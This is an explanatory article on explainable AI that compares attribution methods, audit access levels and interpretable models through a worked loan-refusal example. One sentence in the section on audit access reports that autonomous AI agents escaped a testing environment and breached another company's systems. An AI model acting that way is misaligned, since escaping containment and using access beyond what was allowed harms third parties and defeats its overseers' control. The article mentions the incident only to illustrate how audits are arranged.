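# Explaining deployed machine-learning models: feature weights, decision paths and training-data coverage

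## What an explanation of a deployed model is asked to show

Banks, hospitals and technology companies use machine-learning models to score loan applications, read medical images and answer questions in ordinary language. A developer builds such a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a collection of past cases, the training data. A deployed model is one in use on real cases, and its parameters stay fixed until the next update. Its inputs, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word, are called features. A large neural network can have many millions of parameters, and a person who read them all would learn almost nothing about why the model produced a particular output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to explain such outputs.

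People affected by a model's decisions, and people who run or audit the model, want to know which features counted and by how much, how the model got from the input to the decision, and whether the training data included similar cases. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four yes-or-no factors: a short credit history, high utilisation (the applicant already uses most of the credit open to her), a delinquency (a seriously late payment in the past) and many recent inquiries by other lenders. The model computes the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that she defaults divided by the chance that she does not:

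log-odds = −8 + 4 × (short history AND high utilisation) + 3 × (delinquency) + 2.5 × (many inquiries)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if false, so the 4 applies only to someone with both a short history and high utilisation. The lender refuses anyone whose log-odds exceed −2, a default risk of about 12%. Our applicant has all four factors. Her log-odds are −8 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, a risk of about 82%, so the lender refuses her.

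The weights of 4, 3 and 2.5 come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), which uses them to discuss the notices that American lenders send to applicants they turn down. The constant of −8, the cut-off and the percentages are additions to the paper's example.

An explanation of the refusal also needs a reference, the case or group of cases with which the refused applicant is compared. Here the reference is an approved applicant with none of the four factors, whose log-odds are −8, which leaves a gap of 9.5 to explain. A different reference would change the explanation. For example, if the approved applicant already had many inquiries, the inquiries would explain none of the gap. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refusal notice needs a reference close to the standard for approval, because the notice explains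 why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. An applicant with a clean record far exceeds that standard, and is useful as a reference mainly because she keeps the arithmetic simple.

Either a longer credit history or lower utilisation would bring the applicant's log-odds down to −2.5, and the lender would approve her. Clearing only the delinquency would leave them at −1.5, and clearing only the inquiries would leave them at −1, so the lender would still refuse her in either case.

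### Weights, path and coverage

To show which features counted, an explanation gives a feature attribution, a number for each feature that measures how much it contributed to the output. Some of these numbers follow directly from the lender's formula. Compared with the reference, the delinquency raised the applicant's log-odds by 3 and the inquiries raised them by 2.5. Short history and high utilisation together raised them by 4, but neither had any effect alone, so dividing the 4 between them requires a convention, and attribution methods use different ones.

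Even a complete set of weights would not show the decision path, the steps by which the system reaches a score. The lender could replace its formula with a table of sixteen stored scores, one for each combination of the four factors, or with a neural network trained to return the same sixteen scores. Each applicant would get the same score from all three systems, and an attribution computed only from inputs and outputs would also be the same. But the formula adds penalties, the table looks up a row, and the network may compute the score in a way that nobody has worked out. The difference will matter a good deal to an engineer who has to repair a fault, though it may not matter to the applicant.

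Neither the weights nor the path shows what data the model learned from. Suppose the lender fitted the formula to 40,000 past borrowers, of whom nine had all four factors. The 82% figure would then rest mostly on penalties estimated from other people and added together, and the applicant could fairly complain that the sum had hardly been tested on anyone like her. Her complaint would be much weaker if the data included 3,000 such borrowers, though the formula could be identical in both cases. Training-data coverage is the extent to which the training data included cases like the one being explained, and someone could know it exactly without knowing which factor led to the application's rejection.

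*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of the field, provides a conceptual basis for this separation. It distinguishes what an explanation is about from what it points to, such as the model's inputs, elements inside the model, or the dataset.

Users of AI products ask these questions too. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and related staff at IBM and compiled a bank of questions that users ask about AI products. Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, list 43 of them, including which feature of a case led to the prediction, how the system makes predictions, and how much similar data it learned from. They compared the bank with 218 papers on explaining language-processing models. Several forms of explanation addressed the first two questions, but none addressed the amount of similar data. Shen and Huang left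 that question to the system's documentation.

The IBM designers reported their users' questions second-hand, but Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, collected questions directly from lay people. Their 24 participants came from a job agency and an apartment complex occupied mainly by retirees. Each participant questioned a researcher about an employment-prediction algorithm or a health wristband before deciding whether it should be put into use. The researchers sorted the questions into four categories, one of which was data. Because the participants were evaluating a system and had no refusal to contest, the study is weaker evidence of what a rejected applicant would ask.

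Official guidance makes part of the same distinction. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, has separate entries for a "rationale explanation", which covers the reasons for a decision, and a "data explanation", which includes the data used in training. Under this guidance, feature weights and decision paths both belong to the rationale explanation.

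The answer to one question about a model can depend on the answer to another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure differs with age, a good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, and many attribution methods will then give age some weight. A doctor who concludes from that weight that older patients are more likely to have the disease will be wrong, even though the model does use age. To interpret the weight correctly, she has to know how the features vary together in the training data.

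### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one decision, for example "The delinquency added 3 to this applicant's log-odds." A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many cases, for example "A delinquency counts against an applicant more than a run of inquiries does." That global explanation does not help a refused applicant who has never missed a payment.

The lender's formula is a readable model, as are scorecards and short rule lists, because its own structure shows how it decides. A hospital's neural network for chest X-rays is not readable in this way, so its developers might compute a heatmap that marks the regions of the image that mattered most. The heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, one produced after training for a model that was not built to be readable. It is separate from the network, and the two can disagree. A readable model avoids that risk, but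 Haufe and colleagues insist that even a simple model cannot be interpreted unambiguously until the reader knows how its training data arose. The doctor could make the same mistake even if the blood-pressure model were a two-term sum.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how sensible it seems to a person. If the lender told our applicant that her income was too low, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because the formula contains no income term. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. A heatmap that highlights a printed label in the corner of an X-ray looks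 absurd, but it may accurately show that the network relies on the label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that a person who sees an unexpected heatmap cannot tell whether the explanation or the model has failed.

Faithfulness can also mean different things. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a bare list of reasons leaves unclear whether the decision depended on those reasons or whether they were enough to produce it. Suppose a notice names the delinquency and the inquiries. Without them the applicant's log-odds would have been −4 and the lender would have approved her, so the refusal did depend on them. But someone with only those two factors has log-odds of −2.5 and is approved, so they are not enough to produce a refusal. The notice is therefore faithful only if the lender meant that the refusal depended on them. With language models, nobody can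 observe the decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Who can see what

What a person can find out about a model depends on whether she can query it, see its parameters or see its training data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) use "black-box access" to mean that an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's inner workings, including its parameters and its activations, which are the intermediate values a network computes while producing an output. They class training data as "outside-the-box" access, along with code, documentation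 and the developer's internal evaluations. An auditor may therefore have every parameter of a model without knowing what cases it was trained on.

These levels match the three questions only roughly. An auditor who can query the lender's model needs sixteen queries to obtain every possible score, and she can work out the weights from the scores if the lender returns the log-odds. If it returns only "approve" or "refuse", three of the sixteen combinations end in refusal. All three have short history and high utilisation, plus a delinquency, many inquiries or both. From these decisions, delinquency and inquiries look interchangeable, and she cannot see the difference between 3 and 2.5. She would need the parameters to trace the path, and the training file or a trustworthy summary of it to assess coverage.

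*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sets out who usually has which kind of access. A developer's own teams have white-box access and can also examine the training data. Trusted outside auditors tend to have grey-box access, which is intermediate and may include documentation and controlled testing. Regulators have grey-box or white-box access, while independent researchers and ordinary users can only query the model. A loan applicant usually has less access than any of them, because she sees one output for one input and cannot resubmit her file without the delinquency to see whether the output changes.

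The company that makes the decision may also be poorly placed, because the deployer is not always the developer. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) describes a regulated firm that uses a vendor's model through a managed connection. The firm controls its own case data and can log inputs and outputs, but it cannot access the model's parameters or activations or see the base model's training data. The vendor may also update the model while the firm is using it. Such a firm could not answer an applicant's question about training-data coverage.

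Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box access as the minimum, partly because it protects trade secrets and works for any type of model. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more. Cen and Alur accept that querying a model is not sufficient in every context, which narrows the disagreement.

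The company often sets the terms of an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

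### Kinds of evidence

Real datasets don't record why a model decided as it did, so researchers can't check an explanation by waiting for the outcome, as they can with a forecast. Some instead prove theorems about what an explanation method can deliver. Others run known-answer tests, in which they fix in advance what a correct explanation must contain. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses such tests with artificial images, tables and time series whose construction determines the correct explanation.

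A response test changes the input, the model or the training set and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. An explanation can pass this test and still mislead. For example, removing age from the blood-pressure model would make its predictions worse, so an explanation that names age would pass, but the doctor could still believe that age is a sign of the disease.

Experiments with people measure understanding, which *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats as a state of the user, distinct from the correctness of the explanation. Researchers also observe deployed systems and record what explanations people actually receive. Dembinsky and colleagues, who drew on 362 publications about evaluation, caution that tests that modify the model or need a purpose-built set-up can compare methods but do not measure the quality of a given explanation in use.

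| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | What holds for every model and method that meets the stated assumptions | Whether a given deployed model meets them, or how often a possible failure occurs |
| Known-answer test | Whether a method recovers an answer that the experimenter fixed in advance | Whether it would do as well on a real model with no answer key |
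| Response test | Whether the output changes as the explanation implies | Why the model depends on a feature, or whether the altered case could occur in life |
| Experiment with people | Whether explanations change what people understand or decide in the task studied | Whether the explanations are faithful |
| Observation of deployed systems | What explanations people receive and what happens afterwards | In most cases, whether those explanations are correct or caused what followed |

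## How methods assign weights to input features

The refused applicant's log-odds differ from the reference applicant's by 9.5. Every method below that works on the log-odds and uses this reference assigns 3 of this difference to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. The methods treat the remaining 4, a joint penalty for short history and high utilisation, differently enough to change the reasons the lender would give the applicant.

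Most methods compare the model's output with and without certain features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods do this. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest calculation removes one of the applicant's four factors and holds the other three fixed. Removing her short history lowers her log-odds from 1.5 to −2.5, so history gets a weight of 4. Utilisation also gets 4, because removing it cancels the same penalty. Delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5. Occlusion applies the same idea to images, covering one patch at a time and recording the change in the score.

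The reverse calculation starts from the reference applicant and adds each factor on its own. Neither a short history nor high utilisation alone changes her log-odds, so the attributions are 0, 0, 3 and 2.5.

Neither set of numbers adds up to 9.5. Removing factors gives a total of 13.5, which counts the joint penalty twice, and adding them gives 5.5, which misses it. A method is complete if its attributions always sum to the model's output minus the reference output:

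φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the model, x is the case, x′ is the reference and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. If the reference is a group of cases, their average output replaces f(x′).

An attribution method is linear if, when a model is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the same weighted sum of its attributions in those two models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a narrower version that applies only when a model adds up a separate function of each feature. Each feature should then get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Removing or adding one feature at a time is linear but not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods with both properties can do no better than guessing at how a flexible model responds to a change in one feature.

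The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at the case, measures how fast the output changes as one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. A yes-or-no factor cannot change slightly, so the formula must first be extended to values between 0 and 1. Writing the joint penalty as 4 × history × utilisation does this. The gradient is then 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 at the applicant, which matches the effects of removing each factor alone, and 0, 0, 3 and 2.5 at the reference applicant, which matches the effects of adding each factor alone.

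The gradient needs no reference, but it measures only the effect of very small changes around the case. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. The output goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Similarly, if a lender stopped adding to its penalty after five inquiries, the gradient for inquiries would be zero for an applicant with eight, even though the applicant had been penalised for them.

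### LIME

LIME explains one output by fitting a small linear model to the original model's behaviour around that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make altered copies of the case. For text this means deleting words, and for an image it means greying out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
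4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, usually with a limit on the number of features, and report its coefficients.

In the loan example, each factor in a copy independently keeps the applicant's value with probability p and otherwise takes the reference applicant's value. Short history adds 4 to a copy's score only if the copy also has high utilisation, which has probability p. The fitted coefficient for history is therefore 4p, and the same argument gives 4p for utilisation. Each coefficient is 3.6 when p = 0.9 and 2 when p = 0.5. The coefficients approach 4 as p approaches 1, matching the result of removing a factor from the applicant, and approach 0 as p approaches 0, matching the result of adding a factor to the reference applicant.

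With p = 0.9, the fitted model predicts log-odds of 1.46 for the applicant, close to the true 1.5, but −11.24 for the reference applicant, whose true figure is −8. With p = 0.5, its predictions are too low by 1 for both. The narrow neighbourhood (p = 0.9) therefore gives a more accurate fit near the applicant but a much less accurate one further away.

In practice the software's settings determine the neighbourhood. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analysed LIME's default version for tables of numbers. This version divides each feature into four ranges at the quartiles of a training set, draws a range for each feature at random, and weights each copy by exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features whose range has changed and ν is the width. If LIME switched the four loan factors on and off with equal probability, this weighting would be equivalent to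 p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/2ν²)). The paper gives the default width as √(0.75n) for n features. For the loan, the default width is about 1.7, which makes p about 0.54 and gives history and utilisation about 2.2 each, less than the inquiries. Reducing the width to about 0.5 would give them 3.6 each.

No width is obviously correct. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that a wider neighbourhood makes repeated runs more consistent but makes the linear model fit the original less closely. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data and found that changing the width could drastically change the explanation. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis suggests this happens because most copies have almost no weight at small widths, so LIME's built-in penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit. They also point out that LIME draws each feature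 independently. Two features that always move together in the training data will therefore vary separately in LIME's copies, and the linear model will learn from cases that could not occur.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. In an explanation the players are features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The attribution of feature i is

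φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all n features arrive in random order. So φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i arrives.

The four loan factors can be added in 24 orders. History adds 4 to the log-odds in the half where utilisation comes before it and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Utilisation's value is also 2. The values are complete, meaning that they sum to the full difference of 9.5 between the reference applicant and the refused one, because the four steps in every order sum to 9.5. Each value is a share of the credit for that difference, and it would be wrong to read it as a prediction, since no change to the applicant's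 history, whatever her other factors, would move the log-odds by 2.

Shapley values seem to divide credit among features in a way that matches intuition. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a model in which fever and cough raised disease risk only when both were present, and asked them to divide a 60-point rise between the two. The most common answer was an equal split.

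Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to single predictions. They proved that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must account for the whole output, and a missing feature must get zero. The third condition, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The theorem takes as given the function v, which assigns a model output to each subset of features, so someone still has to choose v.

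One choice that affects the weights is which output to explain. Suppose v is 1 when the lender refuses and 0 when it approves. History and utilisation then get 5/12 each, while delinquency and inquiries get 1/12 each. This is because refusal requires both a short history and high utilisation, whereas delinquency and inquiries can substitute for each other. Delinquency and inquiries ranked highest on the log-odds scale, so changing the output reversed the ranking even though the model, the reference and the method stayed the same.

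The choice of reference matters just as much. An applicant with a short history and no other factor also has log-odds of −8, so using her as the reference leaves the gap at 9.5. But the short history now gets 0, because both applicants have it, and utilisation gets the full 4. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematical choices inside these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs.

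### How to fill in an absent feature

A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so an attribution method must substitute a value. If it uses a single reference case, it takes the value from that case. If it uses a group of reference cases, it can compute the attributions against each one and average them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this averaging is correct for Shapley values when the method draws absent features independently of those present. Using one "average borrower" as the reference case gives the same result for a linear model, but not in general.

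Conditional filling, the alternative to independent filling, draws the absent features only from cases that resemble the applicant on the features present. If x_S is the applicant's values on the features in S, and X is a case from the reference group, then v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X_rest) under independent filling and the average of f(X) among cases with X_S = x_S under conditional filling. The two averages are equal when the features are independent of one another.

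Independent and conditional filling can differ on whether a feature gets any weight. Suppose the applicant's file also contains a debt-collection record, which the lender's formula ignores. Half of past borrowers had both a delinquency and such a record, and the other half had neither. The delinquency term averages 1.5 over these borrowers and is 3 for the applicant, which leaves a difference of 1.5 to explain. Independent filling assigns all of it to the delinquency. Conditional filling assigns 0.75 to each feature, because either one reveals the other. An engineer who wants to know what the formula uses would find the conditional result wrong, but an analyst who wants to know which facts about a borrower are informative might prefer it.

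A causal version also needs a diagram of which features influence which, because it sets the features in S to the applicant's values and lets the others respond as they would in the world. If delinquencies lead to collection records, setting the record to "yes" leaves the delinquency unchanged, and the record gets a weight of 0. If the influence ran the other way, the record would get 0.75. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls this causal version "interventional", but Sarpong and Commey, like much of the literature, use that term for independent filling.

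Researchers have argued for both common versions, conditional and independent filling. Covert and colleagues hold that only conditional filling is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional filling confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that independent filling tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. For credit and other tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend independent filling by default, with a discussion of the conditional version where features are structurally connected. More careful measurement cannot settle the disagreement, because the two versions measure different things. The known-answer tests address how accurate each one is when features are correlated.

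Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and then assumed independence to make it easier to compute, so a report labelled "SHAP" may contain either version. The conditional version needs an estimate of how the absent features vary given the present ones, for every set of present features except the empty set and the full one. With 14 columns, there are 16,382 such sets. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) simplifies this by assuming that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses models pre-trained to make predictions on new tables.

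### The cost of exact Shapley values

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets of features. Four features give 16 sets, 20 give about a million, and 100 give more than 10³⁰. Each set may also require an average over many reference cases. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features.

Beyond that, software has to approximate. It can sample random orders and average the steps, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also introduced, instead fits a linear model as LIME does, and weights each copy according to how many features it keeps. For four features, copies that keep one or three have a weight of 1/4 and copies that keep two have a weight of 1/8. The fit must also match the model exactly when all features or none are present. With these weights, no penalty term and every possible copy included, the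 coefficients are the Shapley values, a result that LIME's own weights do not guarantee.

For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues' Tree SHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values without evaluating every set of features separately. This is possible because each tree has a limited number of leaves, and many different sets of features lead to the same leaf. The algorithm descends each tree once, tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would flow down every branch. It tracks each size separately because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on set size. When a split uses a feature that is absent from a set, the algorithm follows both branches, weighting each by the proportion of training cases that took it. Because Shapley values are linear, it can then add up the results for the separate trees.

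Tree SHAP reduces the computation from the order of T × L × 2ⁿ to the order of T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves in a tree, n the number of features and D the maximum depth. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. The method removes the sampling error, but users must still choose how to fill in absent features. Current versions offer both the proportional rule and independent filling, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

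### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy for the gradient's blindness to flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from the reference to the case and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the loan example, all four factors rise together from 0 to 1 as α does. The gradient for history at each point is 4α, because utilisation has reached α, and it averages 2 over the path, so history gets 2. Utilisation gets 2 by the same calculation, delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the changes in the model's output along a path sum to the difference between its outputs at the two ends.

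Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values for this formula, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). The first input is smaller all along the straight path between these points, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

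Integrated Gradients also depends on how the model behaves between real cases. The lender could write the joint penalty as 4 × history² × utilisation without changing the scores of the sixteen real combinations, but Integrated Gradients would then assign 2.67 to history and 1.33 to utilisation. Shapley values computed from a real reference case would not change, because they use only the sixteen combinations.

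The method is practical for image networks because it needs far fewer gradient calculations than an image has features. Sundararajan and colleagues report that it needs between 20 and 300, whereas a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. The model must be smooth enough to have gradients, and the user needs access to them, which someone who can only query the model lacks. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference for object recognition. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so a black mark gets no attribution however strongly the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead.

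The 2017 paper also argued that only the straight path satisfies its axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It provides four other sets of axioms that do uniquely identify integrated gradients, each within a specified class of methods.

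### Measures over many cases

Permutation importance is a global measure. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases in a test set, leaves the other features unchanged and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling is a form of independent filling, which ignores the relationships between features, so it can give a 19-year-old thirty years of credit history. The result also depends on which cases are in the test set. If 5% of borrowers have a delinquency, shuffling that feature changes the scores of about one borrower in ten. If half have many inquiries, shuffling changes the scores of half the borrowers. Inquiries could therefore rank above delinquencies across the portfolio, even though a delinquency affects an individual's score more.

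Partial dependence shows how the average output varies with one feature. For each value z it sets the feature to z in every case, keeps the other features as they are and averages the outputs:

PDᵢ(z) = (1/N) × Σ f(z, other features of case j)

where the sum runs over the N cases. If 30% of borrowers have high utilisation, a short history raises the average log-odds by 1.2. That figure is right for the average and wrong for every borrower, since the effect is 4 for the 30% and 0 for everyone else.

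Software for tree models often reports other global measures, such as the number of splits that use a feature or the total reduction in error from those splits. Lundberg and colleagues show that both can fall when a model relies more on the feature. In their example, an extra penalty for cough makes cough matter more than fever, but both measures rank cough below fever. Permutation importance and the average size of the SHAP values correctly rank cough higher.

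### Choosing two principal reasons

Shanklin and colleagues explain that American lenders must list the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and discuss one US bank's proposal to use Shapley values to select those reasons. Suppose our lender names two reasons.

| Method | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Sum | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor, or gradient at the applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 | How far would her log-odds fall if only this factor changed? |
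| Linear fit, p = 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.5 | 12.7 | How much does the factor add, on average, in close variants of her file? |
| Linear fit, p = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | How much does it add, on average, over all sixteen combinations? |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | How much does it add, on average, when the factors arrive in random order? |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | How much does it add when all four grow together from the reference? |
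| Add one factor to the reference | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | How much would this factor alone add to a clean record? |

The notice would list her short history and high utilisation under the first two methods, and the delinquency and the inquiries under the other four. All the numbers are correct, but they are not equally useful to her. Lower utilisation alone would have got her approved, while clearing only the delinquency or only the inquiries would not. The Shapley values will mislead her if she uses the notice to decide what to fix first. They are better suited to explaining how the whole gap of 9.5 arose.

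Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that a study should state them. They group these choices under five headings: the value function v, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered copies, and the conservation rule, by which some methods for neural networks pass the output back through the layers. They also propose a ten-item checklist, which is not an agreed standard. It covers the model and the output explained, the definition and grouping of features, the reference, the way of filling in absent features, and the path or sampling scheme. It also covers which axioms hold, how large the approximation error is, whether the attribution changes when the model's parameters are randomised, how it scores on tests of faithfulness and stability, and which known failures may apply. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the level of detail they want with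 a report on a made-up credit model with 14 columns, in which they specify 1,000 reference cases from the training data and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

They also argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. The loan example suggests that this is too strict. History gets 4 when the lender removes it from the applicant and 0 when the lender adds it to the reference, and this difference shows that history has an effect only in combination with another factor.

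The item on grouping may matter most for this applicant. If the lender treated short history and high utilisation as a single feature, such as "heavy use of a short credit record", every method in the table would assign 4 to that feature, 3 to the delinquency and 2.5 to the inquiries, for a total of 9.5. The notice would then list the combined feature and the delinquency, whichever method the lender used.

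## How methods trace the path from input to decision

Grouping short history with high utilisation determines what the notice should list, but it does not show how the lender's system combines the two. If the system is a formula, people can read it. For more complicated systems, researchers look for similar cases that get a different decision, trace the activity inside the network or, with a language model, read its written reasoning.

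### Trees, scorecards and additive models

A decision tree has the most literal path. The lender could test for a short history, then high utilisation, then a delinquency, then many inquiries. It would approve as soon as either of the first two was absent, refuse as soon as either of the last two was present, and approve everyone else. This tree agrees with the formula's decision on all sixteen combinations. Our applicant's path ends at the delinquency, so the tree never tests her inquiries. That path is accurate only for this tree. A tree that tests inquiries before delinquencies makes the same sixteen decisions, but her path through it ends at the inquiries.

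Algorithms can learn trees and rule lists this short from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the task as minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. The CORELS algorithm solved this problem for criminal records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The resulting rule list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

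A scorecard adds points instead. Rudin's example, built by the RiskSLIM algorithm, has five items and predicts arrest within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, as does being 18 to 24 at release, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2. The log-odds of arrest are the score minus 1, so this person's predicted risk is 73.1%. RiskSLIM searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fit the data well, with a penalty of λ for each item on the card. Requiring whole numbers makes the search much harder, but Rudin warns that rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression tends to give inaccurate cards.

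Additive models allow curves as well as points:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the chance of default, and g converts it to log-odds. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. The lender's formula already has this form, with β₀ = −8, two single-feature terms and one pair term.

Leaving out the pair can change a decision. If all sixteen combinations were equally common, the best least-squares fit without the pair would replace the joint penalty with −1 + 2 × history + 2 × utilisation, and every score would be wrong by 1. If our applicant lowered her utilisation, the original formula would approve her, but the model without the pair would give her log-odds of −1.5 and refuse her again.

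In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns such curves from data. It starts with a constant prediction and computes the error for each training case. It fits a shallow tree to those errors using only the first feature, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. It recomputes the errors and does the same with the next feature, cycling repeatedly through all the features. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01 for the best results. Each feature's trees add up to a lookup table. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains that repeating the process on resampled data smooths the steps in the curve and gives confidence intervals for it.

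An algorithm ranks every possible pair of features, and the software keeps the top ten by default, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). A table with 14 feature columns has 91 pairs. An EBM always includes at least one term per feature, and the same paper warns that a model with hundreds of terms becomes much less transparent.

An EBM uses a low learning rate so that the order of the features does not matter. For the borrowers whose delinquencies and debt-collection records always occur together, if each step removed 1% of the remaining error, the feature that came first would end up with 50.3% of the penalty of 3, and the other with 49.7%. An EBM would therefore assign a penalty of about 1.5 to each. If each step removed all of the remaining error, the first feature would receive the whole penalty. As with age in the blood-pressure model, the EBM uses the collection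 record, but that does not mean the record causes default.

Reading any of these models requires access to the model, so even a simple one cannot be read if its owner keeps it secret. An applicant with a printed scorecard needs nothing else. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be readable if the company released it.

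### Whether readable models cost accuracy

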